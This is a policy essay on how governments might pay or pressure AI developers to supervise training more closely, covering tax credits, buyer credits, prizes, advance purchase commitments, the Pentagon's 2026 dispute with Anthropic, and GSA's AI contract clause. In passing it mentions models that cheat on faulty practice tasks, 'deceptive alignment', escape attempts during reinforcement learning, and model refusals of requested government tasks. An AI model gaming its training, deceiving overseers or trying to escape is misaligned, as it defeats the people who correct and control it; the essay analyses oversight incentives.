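Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to the developer. A 25% tax credit reduces the cost to $7.5 million and makes the project profitable, however rich the company is. But if the same engineers could earn the company $15 million by working on a more capable model, it would still assign them to the model. The credit therefore works best when a company can hire more people, but the most skilled people in AI are scarce.

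### Evidence from rare diseases

Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. According to RAPS (2017), a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, the law's main test is whether the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States or the company can show that it doesn't expect to recover its costs. The original tax credit covered half the cost of clinical tests. The law also waived some fees and gave an approved drug seven years of exclusive sales for that disease.

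More than 550 treatments won approval in the law's first 35 years, according to the trade magazine MM+M, which calls the tax credit the key driver. But companies received the credit and the exclusive sales rights together, so we can't tell from the total how much the credit contributed. For a drug that sold well, seven years without direct competition may have been worth more than the credit.

A later change makes it easier to separate the effect of the tax credit from that of the exclusive sales period. In 2017 Congress cut the credit from 50% to 25% but left the exclusive sales period unchanged. Officials expected the cut to save $32.5 billion over ten years, RAPS reported. *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022) reports a negative association between the cut and the number of drugs in development. This master's thesis is only suggestive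 evidence, but the result is in the direction Arbel would expect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides which drugs qualify for the drug credit. According to RAPS, a company can claim only for costs between the day the FDA designates a drug as an orphan drug and the day it approves the drug. Human trials are easy to distinguish from a company's other work. AI safety research has no equivalent of the FDA, and the same staff may work on safety and capability in the same week.

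There is more evidence on research credits in general. In *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002) studied nine countries from 1979 to 1997 and found that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 1% in the short run and nearly 10% in the long run. At the long-run rate, a developer that spends $100 million a year on safety research would add roughly $25 million with a 25% credit, and the government would pay about $31 million. But the short-run response is about a tenth of that, which is a serious weakness in an industry that changes every few months.

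### When companies relabel ordinary spending

Companies can report more research spending without doing more research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a Chinese programme that gave companies a large tax cut if they spent at least a set share of their sales on research. If that share is 3%, a company with sales of 1 billion yuan that spends 29 million on research falls just short. Spending another 1 million yuan could bring it a tax cut worth many times as much. Economists call this jump in the tax benefit a "notch".

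Companies responded strongly, but Chen, Liu and colleagues explained in an earlier summary that the companies had relabelled administrative costs and other expenses as research. Relabelled expenses made up an estimated 24.2% of reported research spending. If a developer padded a $60 million safety claim to the same degree, it would do about $45 million of real work, and a nominal 25% credit would cost the government 33 cents for each dollar of real work.

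Tax incentives can still be worthwhile despite relabelling. The study found that real research rose too, and that the programme was worth its cost if other companies benefited modestly from the research. In the study's simulations, notches also worked better than ordinary credits where relabelling was common. One likely reason is that a company gains nothing by relabelling beyond the threshold, whereas an ordinary credit rewards every relabelled dollar. For AI, a notch could be a fixed payment to developers that reach a defined level of supervision. This would also avoid the problem that developers can't claim the costs of delay.

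American auditors would have to judge how much of their time highly paid employees spent on safety. The existing research credit has no cap on salaries, according to KPMG (2026), though examiners look more closely at very high pay and consider an employee's activities, not just the job title. An engineer on $2 million a year who spends half her time on safety adds $1 million to her company's claim. If the company says 80%, it gains another $150,000 from a 25% credit, and auditors may not be able to tell from its records which figure is right.

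### Can anyone tell safety work from capability work?

Arbel calls this the most serious objection to his proposal. He replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capability, so it would make little sense for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially if doing so risked their reputation.

That answers only part of the objection. A company doesn't need an elaborate scheme to collect money for work it was already doing, as the Chinese companies showed. The threat to its reputation may also be weak, because US tax returns are confidential. The duty to publish findings that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would help more, because outside researchers could see what the public had paid for.

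Test results aren't a reliable measure of safety work either. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared dozens of models' general capability scores with their results on safety tests and found that more capable models did better on many of the safety tests. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. Other tests, including some of resistance to misuse, did not follow this pattern. The models studied are now more than two years old, but Arbel still cited the correlation in April 2026.

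A fairer test compares versions of the same model. The automated alignment researchers described earlier passed such a test on all ten faults, so safety can improve without a matching gain in capability, at least on small models. A tax authority could ask for similar before-and-after results. It would still have trouble with work that improves both safety and capability, such as repairing practice tasks that teach a model to cheat. Rejecting that work because it also helps sales would discourage some of the most useful supervision.

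Safety tools can also serve a company's political interests. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use protective technologies partly to steer governments towards voluntary standards, and that it takes technical expertise to judge whether these tools provide the promised protection. This is an argument about motives and doesn't measure how often companies do this, but it is another reason not to let the companies claiming support define what counts as safety work.

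### Credits for customers

Arbel would also reward buyers. A business might get a 10% tax credit for every token it bought from a certified AI service. Certification would cover resistance to attacks, safeguards against misuse, how well people can interpret the model's reasoning, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Narotzki reports that the 2025 draft suggested standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

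Because this credit depends on sales rather than costs, it can compensate a developer for delay. Suppose eligible customers buy $1 billion of the developer's services a year. The government pays them $100 million, and the developer needs to capture only $30 million of that, through higher prices or extra sales, to justify closer supervision. The credit would cost more than three times as much as a direct payment of $31 million. If rivals also obtained certification, none would gain an advantage, but any that dropped out would lose customers.

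A buyer credit can also influence developers outside the United States. Arbel points to foreign manufacturers that redesigned appliances and cars to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. An inspector can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but tests for deceptive alignment are still unreliable, so a certificate based on those tests could give customers false confidence.

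### Medals and leaderboards

Recognition costs much less. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He also proposes a public leaderboard of the companies that are first to solve recognised safety problems. He hopes the prestige would help developers attract researchers, who already compete for citations and benchmark rankings.

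His main precedent is the Baldrige award for quality, which Congress created in 1987 and which carries no cash prize. An analysis for NIST estimated benefits of about $820 for every dollar of cost. The ratio is that high partly because an award costs little to run, and well-managed companies are also more likely to apply. Similarly, members of a US workplace safety scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but a company needs a good safety record to join, so the scheme may not be the cause of the whole difference.

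Arbel also claims that companies can't reliably fake prestige. But developers can raise their scores on a leaderboard by training for its tests or by making their models more capable. A medal from expert judges would be harder to manipulate, though it would reach only a few companies.

A cash prize could reward a specific invention. In the previous section, a published method that halved delay cut the incentives needed by five developers by a total of $100 million a year. A government paying those incentives could offer a $100 million prize for the method and recover the money after one year of full adoption. But the inventor has little reason to help developers use the method after receiving the prize.

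### Promising to buy a method that doesn't exist

An advance market commitment ties the reward to a product's use. Sponsors make a binding promise to pay a set price for a future product if it meets a stated specification. In the best-known case, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to bring poor countries a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia.

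Each supplier had to provide an agreed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, and received an extra $3.50 per dose for roughly the first fifth. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, 15% of the annual target of 200 million, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The extra payment helped justify new factories, and the price cap kept the vaccine affordable after the fund was spent.

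Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that the vaccine programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and save an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would presumably have been vaccinated anyway. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were well advanced when the donors made their pledge, so the money did more to expand production than to start new research. A reliable way to supervise AI systems more capable than people is much further off than those vaccines were.

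To buy such a method in advance, a government would first need a test that the method could pass or fail. For instance, inspectors could hide faults in 1,000 practice tasks and require the method to find 95% of them while wrongly flagging no more than 2% of the sound tasks. The method would have to do this on the most capable models at the time of purchase, add no more than 20% to the compute used for the tasks it monitored, cause almost no delay and leave the model's other abilities intact. The faults would have to stay secret. The contract would also have to name the judges, set an expiry date and say who could tighten the test if models learned to evade it. If the government could change the terms freely, few suppliers would trust its promise enough to invest.

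The payments could be structured like those for the vaccine. Suppose a $100 million fund paid the supplier $1 for every chip-hour of training that its method monitored. Five developers the size of the one in the example would use up the fund in two and a half years. After that, the supplier would have to license the method for no more than 10 cents per chip-hour, or $800,000 a year for each developer. The government would pay nothing if nobody met the specification, but if the specification was too easy, the government could spend the whole $100 million on a method that missed the most dangerous faults.

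Arbel's own "market guarantees" are looser than this. He would give priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data to companies that lead on safety. He also suggests requiring inventors of safety methods to license their patents to everyone at modest royalties. This would reward inventors while letting rivals use their methods, but only if the inventors patented the methods rather than keeping them secret.

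### Prospects in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to get its 25% credit into the large budget bill of 2025, but Congress passed the bill without it (Axios, 2025). As of September 2025, no US bill offering tax incentives for independent AI security audits had advanced beyond a proposal, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact* (2025). A later House bill offers a 30% credit for training employees in AI, with a limit of $2,500 a year for each employee (FedScoop, *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*).

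Arbel's political case for rewards depends on Congress being reluctant to impose mandates, which may be changing. After the November 2026 elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would press for laws on frontier AI safety, although divided government made the outcome uncertain.

The law firm also describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards. Congress could attach a supervision standard to existing tax benefits in the same way. The developer in the invented case would comply if it stood to lose more than $30 million a year in tax benefits, and the IRS would not have to work out how much of the developer's spending was really for safety.

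## Who had the bargaining power in the 2025 US federal contracts with AI developers?

A procurement condition works only if the developer wants the government's business enough to meet it. In the invented case, that business would have to add more than $30 million a year to the developer's profit. In 2025 the US government signed contracts with four frontier developers. It published no requirement about how they supervised training. Its 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can put on a supplier over safeguards, and how far the supplier can resist.

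### What each side received

In mid-2025 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department wanted to adopt advanced AI faster for national security, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for the US Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for federal agencies, added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule in August 2025. The schedule is a catalogue of products with terms agreed in advance. A listing makes a product easier to buy but doesn't commit any agency to buying it. Over the next two months, GSA announced that all four developers would offer their models to federal agencies for almost nothing.

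| Developer | Ceiling of Pentagon contract | Introductory price for federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1, for all three branches of government |
| Google | $200 million | $0.47 per agency |
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1 per agency for a year |
| xAI | $200 million | $0.42 per agency for 18 months |

The agencies got cheap access to commercial models. The developers earned very little from these offers but gained users and a chance to charge the same agencies full price later.

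None of the published terms of these deals concerned training-time supervision, although the full contracts may contain unreleased terms. Anthropic did go through 18 months of government vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude also received the highest cloud-security authorisations for unclassified government work. So developers will accept lengthy scrutiny to win government business, but these reviews concern the protection of government information, not how a developer corrects its models during training.

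### How much was the money worth?

Anthropic's two-year contract had a ceiling of $200 million, or an average of $100 million a year. That was about 10% of the company's annualised revenue in early 2025, which was roughly $1 billion. By May 2026, annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and $100 million was about 0.2% of it.

However, a ceiling is the most the department may spend, not yearly income, and the department can order far less. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than what customers paid over the past year.

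For a procurement condition, the important figure is the developer's profit on the contract. Even if the department spent the full $100 million a year, the developer in the invented case would need a 30% profit margin to earn the missing $30 million. At half that spending, it would need a 60% margin. The developer might also be able to replace some of the profit. If it is short of chips, it could sell the same computing time to someone else, so losing the contract might cost it almost nothing.

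GSA's deals gave the government even less financial leverage. A hundred agencies paying $1 each bring in $100, which is surely less than it costs to serve them. A developer offering such a deal must expect some other benefit, such as future sales, and the government could influence the developer only by threatening that benefit. The discounts may also strengthen the developer's position over time, because an agency that has built its work around one model will find it expensive to switch when the price rises.

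### What could each side do without the other?

A party's bargaining power depends largely on how well it would do without a deal. In February 2026 Anthropic could easily manage without the Pentagon contract itself, since investors had recently valued the company at around $380 billion (Gold 2026, *The clock is ticking down on a critical Pentagon deadline for Anthropic*).

The greater danger was that other customers would follow the Pentagon's lead. Many of the large companies that buy Claude also work for the US military or might want to. If a ban drove away customers who accounted for 5% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $2.4 billion a year at the May 2026 rate, more than 20 times what the contract could bring in.

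The contract also brought prestige and access to classified work. Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks, while OpenAI and other large rivals had deals only for unclassified ones. But Anthropic had spent a long time qualifying for this work, and the clearance did little to help it sell to ordinary businesses. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once a supplier has invested in serving one customer, that customer can demand better terms because the supplier would lose its investment by walking away.

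The Pentagon also faced a hold-up problem, because it would have to replace every internal system that used Claude if it dropped Claude. One official told Gold that xAI's Grok was ready for classified work, but Grok did not have Claude's reputation for capability. Gregory Allen, a defence analyst, said that military users loved Claude and that, as far as he had heard, its restrictions had never been triggered.

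This gave Anthropic some bargaining power in February, but not for long. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

### The argument over "all lawful uses"

The dispute was over restrictions on what customers may do with a model, not over the supervision of training. A developer could supervise training very closely and still let customers use the model however they liked.

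Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than its commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

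Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every departmental contract for AI services. The companies other than Anthropic that signed classified deals by May presumably accepted the term. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

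An overseas military operation also strained relations. Press reports in the court record identify it as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in the operation, and defence officials then questioned whether they could depend on the model. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

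At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that officials usually reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

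The department sent a final offer the next night. An Anthropic spokesperson told CBS News that the offer's wording would let the safeguards "be disregarded at will" (*Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*). Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### Exclusion and the first rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

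The formal designation in early March was narrower. It barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but not in the rest of their business, as Amodei explained in a statement covered in *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label* (Gold, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and Microsoft kept offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

In practice, it is hard to tell what the ban covers. The National Law Review asks whether it applies to an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a Pentagon contract, and suggests that some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe. The department can therefore influence far more spending than its own.

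Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation under one law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, she found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process and broken the rules for agency decisions.

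The other case went to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which on 8 April refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

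On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. It relied largely on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to the model once Claude was running on military systems. The government later retreated from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

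The remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's critical statements in the press. Judge Lin didn't believe the government really feared sabotage. Just after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it and written "we are very close here". She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for its views.

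### When does training count as manipulation?

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. That conclusion is the most important part of the dispute for developers who supervise training.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
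|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
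| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

Katsas thought "subvert" suggested hostility but "manipulate" did not necessarily do so. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but its motives did not matter under the 2018 law. He could therefore accept Judge Lin's reading of the statute in her case and still rule against the company.

The two courts disagreed about retaliation. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. He pointed out that officials had tolerated the company's campaigning on AI safety for years and had kept pursuing a deal.

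Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", the catch-all phrase at the end of the statute's list, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because the words before it describe sabotage and malicious tampering. She warned that the government could now call any contractor a security risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked. According to the National Law Review, the ruling could also reach ordinary software companies, since a company that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product.

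The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the military usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. But Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

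Both descriptions could be true. Anthropic can't alter a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, but it could train the next version to refuse more. The department could test that version before installing it, though tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

Katsas also wrote that restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency's staff were using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

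Much of training-time supervision teaches a model what not to do. Under the majority's reading, a developer that sells to the Pentagon takes a legal risk whenever this training leads its model to refuse something the Pentagon wants. Suppose closer supervision in the invented case created a 2% yearly chance of an exclusion that would cost the developer $1 billion in profit. The expected cost would be $20 million a year, which would raise the incentive needed from $30 million to $50 million.

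Other kinds of supervision carry much less of this risk. Repairing faulty practice tasks, for example, is unlikely to make a model refuse military work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, possibly by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a full-court rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

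Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The lawsuit was still open in November, with no settlement.

### Does a commander need a model without restrictions?

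The government's best argument is that commanders must know in advance what their tools will do. A Pentagon official told CNN that "you can't lead tactical (operations) by exception" and that the military, as the user, is responsible for keeping its actions legal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of a conservative policy institute that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

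Katsas shared this concern. He worried that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", and that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly mid-operation. If a missile were seconds away, there would be no time to ask the developer for an exception.

This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker reason to call the original one a security risk. Anthropic had openly stated its two restrictions and offered to help the department move to another company's model. The majority answered that ending the contract over the same security concerns would have been just as stigmatising, and that a clean break was simpler than reviewing every system that used Claude.

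However, ending the contract would not have stopped other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The designation does stop them, and this is the main extra harm to Anthropic. It is also the main practical reason for the designation, because Claude could otherwise return to the department's systems inside another company's product.

Both sides worried about reliability. The Pentagon feared a system that would not act when ordered, and Anthropic feared one that would make lethal mistakes. Closer supervision of training can help with both problems, since reviewers can correct needless refusals as well as dangerous errors. A military buyer therefore has its own reasons to ask for closer supervision, even if it rejects all restrictions on use.

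### Pressure in either direction

The Pentagon used its power as a customer to try to loosen a developer's safeguards, but a government could also use that power to tighten them. Hegseth's January memorandum put one term into every new AI contract in the department, and a future secretary could require a standard of supervision in the same way. A developer that could lose billions of dollars in business would have a strong financial reason to accept a condition that cost it a net $30 million a year.

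Anthropic refused even though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It had said that dropping its limits would erode its founding purpose. It was able to refuse because it had so many other customers. By September its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion, and Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the exclusion.

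Anthropic might have grown even faster without the ban, so that growth doesn't show that the refusal cost it little revenue. A smaller developer that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon might have had to give in.

Developers would probably resist a supervision requirement less than Anthropic resisted "all lawful uses", because they already say they want their models to be safe. But if one secretary introduces the requirement by memorandum, another can remove it. Suppose a developer spent $90 million building a monitoring system, and the requirement then brought it a net gain of $30 million a year. The developer would break even only if the requirement lasted at least three years.

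## Can government purchasing rules make suppliers supervise training more closely?

Closer supervision costs a developer about the same whether it sells the finished model to one agency or to a hundred. A government therefore has more influence if all its agencies buy on the same terms. In the hypothetical case, closer supervision is worthwhile for the developer only if government business adds more than $30 million a year to its profit, which requires annual sales of more than $150 million at a 20% profit margin.

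Developers have less reason to meet the requirement if they must comply before they can bid. Suppose three equally strong developers compete for a contract that will earn the winner $60 million a year. Each can expect only $20 million on average, so none would bear a net cost of $30 million to qualify. The government could start the requirement after the award, but the winner will already have trained the model it is selling, so the requirement would have to apply to its next model.

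### Do private customers benefit too?

If a developer sells the same model to everyone, the supervision it adds to win government business also protects private customers and outsiders. In the invented case, society would avoid the full $100 million in expected losses even if the government bought only a small share of the developer's output. Private customers might also pay more for a model that met a federal standard, so the developer would need less revenue from government business to cover the cost of supervision.

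Government purchasing rules have influenced private construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green buildings. Although the rules covered only public buildings, more private developers adopted the standard and more local professionals acquired expertise in it in these cities than in similar ones. Residents of cities that pass green rules may already care more about the environment, which the study tried to account for using matched comparisons and other statistical methods.

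LEED gave private buyers a label they could recognise and architects a skill they could use for other clients. Training-time supervision has no such label, so private buyers are less likely to start asking for it. But if they get the same model as the government, they don't need to ask for it.

### Federal rules for buying AI

In 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the main federal instructions on buying AI, including an April memorandum, M-25-22, on AI purchasing in general. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) connects the memorandum with a wider policy against dependence on a single supplier, and JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes it as part of a push towards American-made systems.

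In July 2025 an executive order directed agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". A December memorandum, M-26-04, made compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", according to an analysis on Mondaq. That wording could expose suppliers to liability under the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim can owe three times the government's loss. Employees who know of a false claim can sue on the government's behalf, and 1,297 such lawsuits were filed in fiscal year 2025.

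The General Services Administration (GSA) then wrote a standard clause for AI contracts, number 552.239-7001. It published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a draft in March and a revised draft in June. The final version, published on 28 September, took effect on 19 October. The table compares the final version with the March draft, using accounts of the final wording from MeriTalk and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

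| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI that a contractor sells to the government or uses on a contract | Products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity |
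| Human oversight | A way for the agency to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did | The same, by "commercially reasonable means" and for the contracted use |
| Intermediate steps | A summary of actions, decisions, choice of model and sources | A summary of the steps the system records, but no explanation of the model's internal reasoning |
| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours of any confirmed or suspected incident | Notice within 72 hours of an incident that affects the model and may affect government data |
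| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Government tests | Automated tests, with a right to suspend use until the supplier fixes any problems | Automated tests, with a right to suspend use at any time |

Contractors won several concessions. Mondaq (2026) reports that the final clause protects more of their existing intellectual property and drops most of the language about bias. FedScoop adds that if the government ends an order because of a contractor's failure, the contractor won't have to pay more than 25% of the order's value to remove the system.

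### How much of the clause concerns training?

The accuracy requirement comes closest to requiring supervision of training, because it explicitly covers how a contractor trains the model. However, the ordinary work of making a chatbot reliable could count as "reasonable efforts," so a developer could comply without monitoring reinforcement learning for escape attempts or checking practice tasks for loopholes.

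The human oversight in the clause happens after training, when agency staff use the finished model. They can see a summary of what the system did and step in if it goes wrong. This may prevent accidents at the agency, but it doesn't correct what the model learned in training.

The seven-day notice is more useful, because a developer that cut back on supervision and released a model with noticeably weaker safeguards would have to tell the government. But a developer that had always supervised poorly would have no decline to report.

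Government tests can also reveal the results of poor supervision, but they are likely to miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves in one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no misbehavior. An agency could improve its chances by testing situations likely to cause misbehavior, but it would have to identify those situations first.

GSA's March draft gave agencies limited access to information about training. It required contractors to list their AI systems and disclose whether they had adapted any of them to outside rules, such as foreign regulations. The earlier Mondaq analysis states that contractors had to disclose their training methods within 30 days of an award, but the draft's text contains no such requirement. Agencies could request other documents, including any they needed to evaluate the system's risks, but only if they already existed,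 so a developer that kept poor records of its supervision would have had little to hand over.

GSA has already used purchasing terms to regulate training for other purposes, so a requirement to supervise training would extend an existing practice. The June draft prohibited contractors from using training data or fine-tuning to give a model partisan views (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The final clause omits that ban but still prohibits contractors from training models on government data without permission.

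### The ban on refusals

The March draft also contained a version of the demand that led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Under the draft, a system could not refuse a task because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". But GSA specified that this did not require retraining a model or changing its weights. The ban therefore applied to the filters and instructions that suppliers place around a model, not to refusals the model had learned in training.

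This would have given developers a reason to build restrictions into the model itself, where an agency can't simply switch them off. But since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic, training a model to refuse tasks has carried its own legal risk.

The June draft kept the ban, but Letson and colleagues note that it narrowed the government's licence from "any lawful Government purpose" to the work described in the contract. Accounts of the final clause by FedScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500 mention neither the ban nor its removal, so it is unclear whether the ban survived. The final clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. A supplier therefore can't rely on its usage policy to avoid work that the contract requires.

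### Other rules about what buyers can't see

The European Union's model contract clauses for high-risk AI, updated in 2025, cover more of the development process than GSA's clause does. If a public buyer chooses to attach them to a contract, the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, apply quality controls to its training data and cooperate with audits. These terms would help the buyer investigate how the supplier built the system, but they don't require any particular level of monitoring or expert review during training.

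The US defence department has more experience of checking suppliers' internal practices. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors follow the security standards in their contracts. A contractor's cybersecurity, like the supervision of a model, is hard to judge from the finished product. Contractors began by assessing themselves, and many would have needed an outside assessment from November 2026. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that an outside assessment would cost a small company roughly $100,000 every three years, on top of the security work itself.

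Contractors' assessments of their own security can be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a security score of 104 out of a possible 110, but a consultant later calculated it as −142. The US Justice Department announced in 2025 that the company had agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act. The case shows that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't always prevent misreporting, though one case can't show how often contractors misreport their security.

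The department then postponed the outside checks by suspending the next phase of CMMC in July 2026, about four months before it was due to begin. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) still requires contractors to meet the underlying security standard and lets officials ask for self-assessments, but it requires officials to remove or revise the certification requirements in existing contracts. Companies that had paid for an outside assessment may have gained little over those that waited. An AI developer deciding whether to build an expensive monitoring system for a government contract would have reason to expect similar reversals.

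### A clause that rewards supervision

A clause for training-time supervision could work as follows:

1. **Coverage.** The clause covers every model the developer trains at or above an agreed size, including those it sells only to private customers. It applies to training that begins at least six months after the award.
2. **Statement.** Each year, a senior executive states in writing what share of reinforcement-learning jobs the developer monitored, what share of practice tasks it checked before use, how many hours of expert review it paid for, and when it trained without the agreed supervision.
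3. **Inspection.** The government's inspectors may choose training jobs at random and examine their logs, alerts and review records at the developer's offices. They may interview the staff involved, but they may not take away model weights or source code.
4. **Payment.** A developer that reaches the agreed level of supervision receives $31 million a year on top of the normal contract price.
5. **Breach.** A developer that reports a lapse within seven days and corrects it within 30 loses only the payment for that period. One that hides a lapse must repay the whole year's money and can lose the contract. A knowingly false statement also brings a claim under the False Claims Act.

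The payment is the same as the subsidy in the invented case. Agencies could instead provide it through a price preference. If they evaluated a compliant developer's bid as though it were 10% lower, a developer with $310 million in annual federal sales could charge up to $31 million more without losing to an equally good rival.

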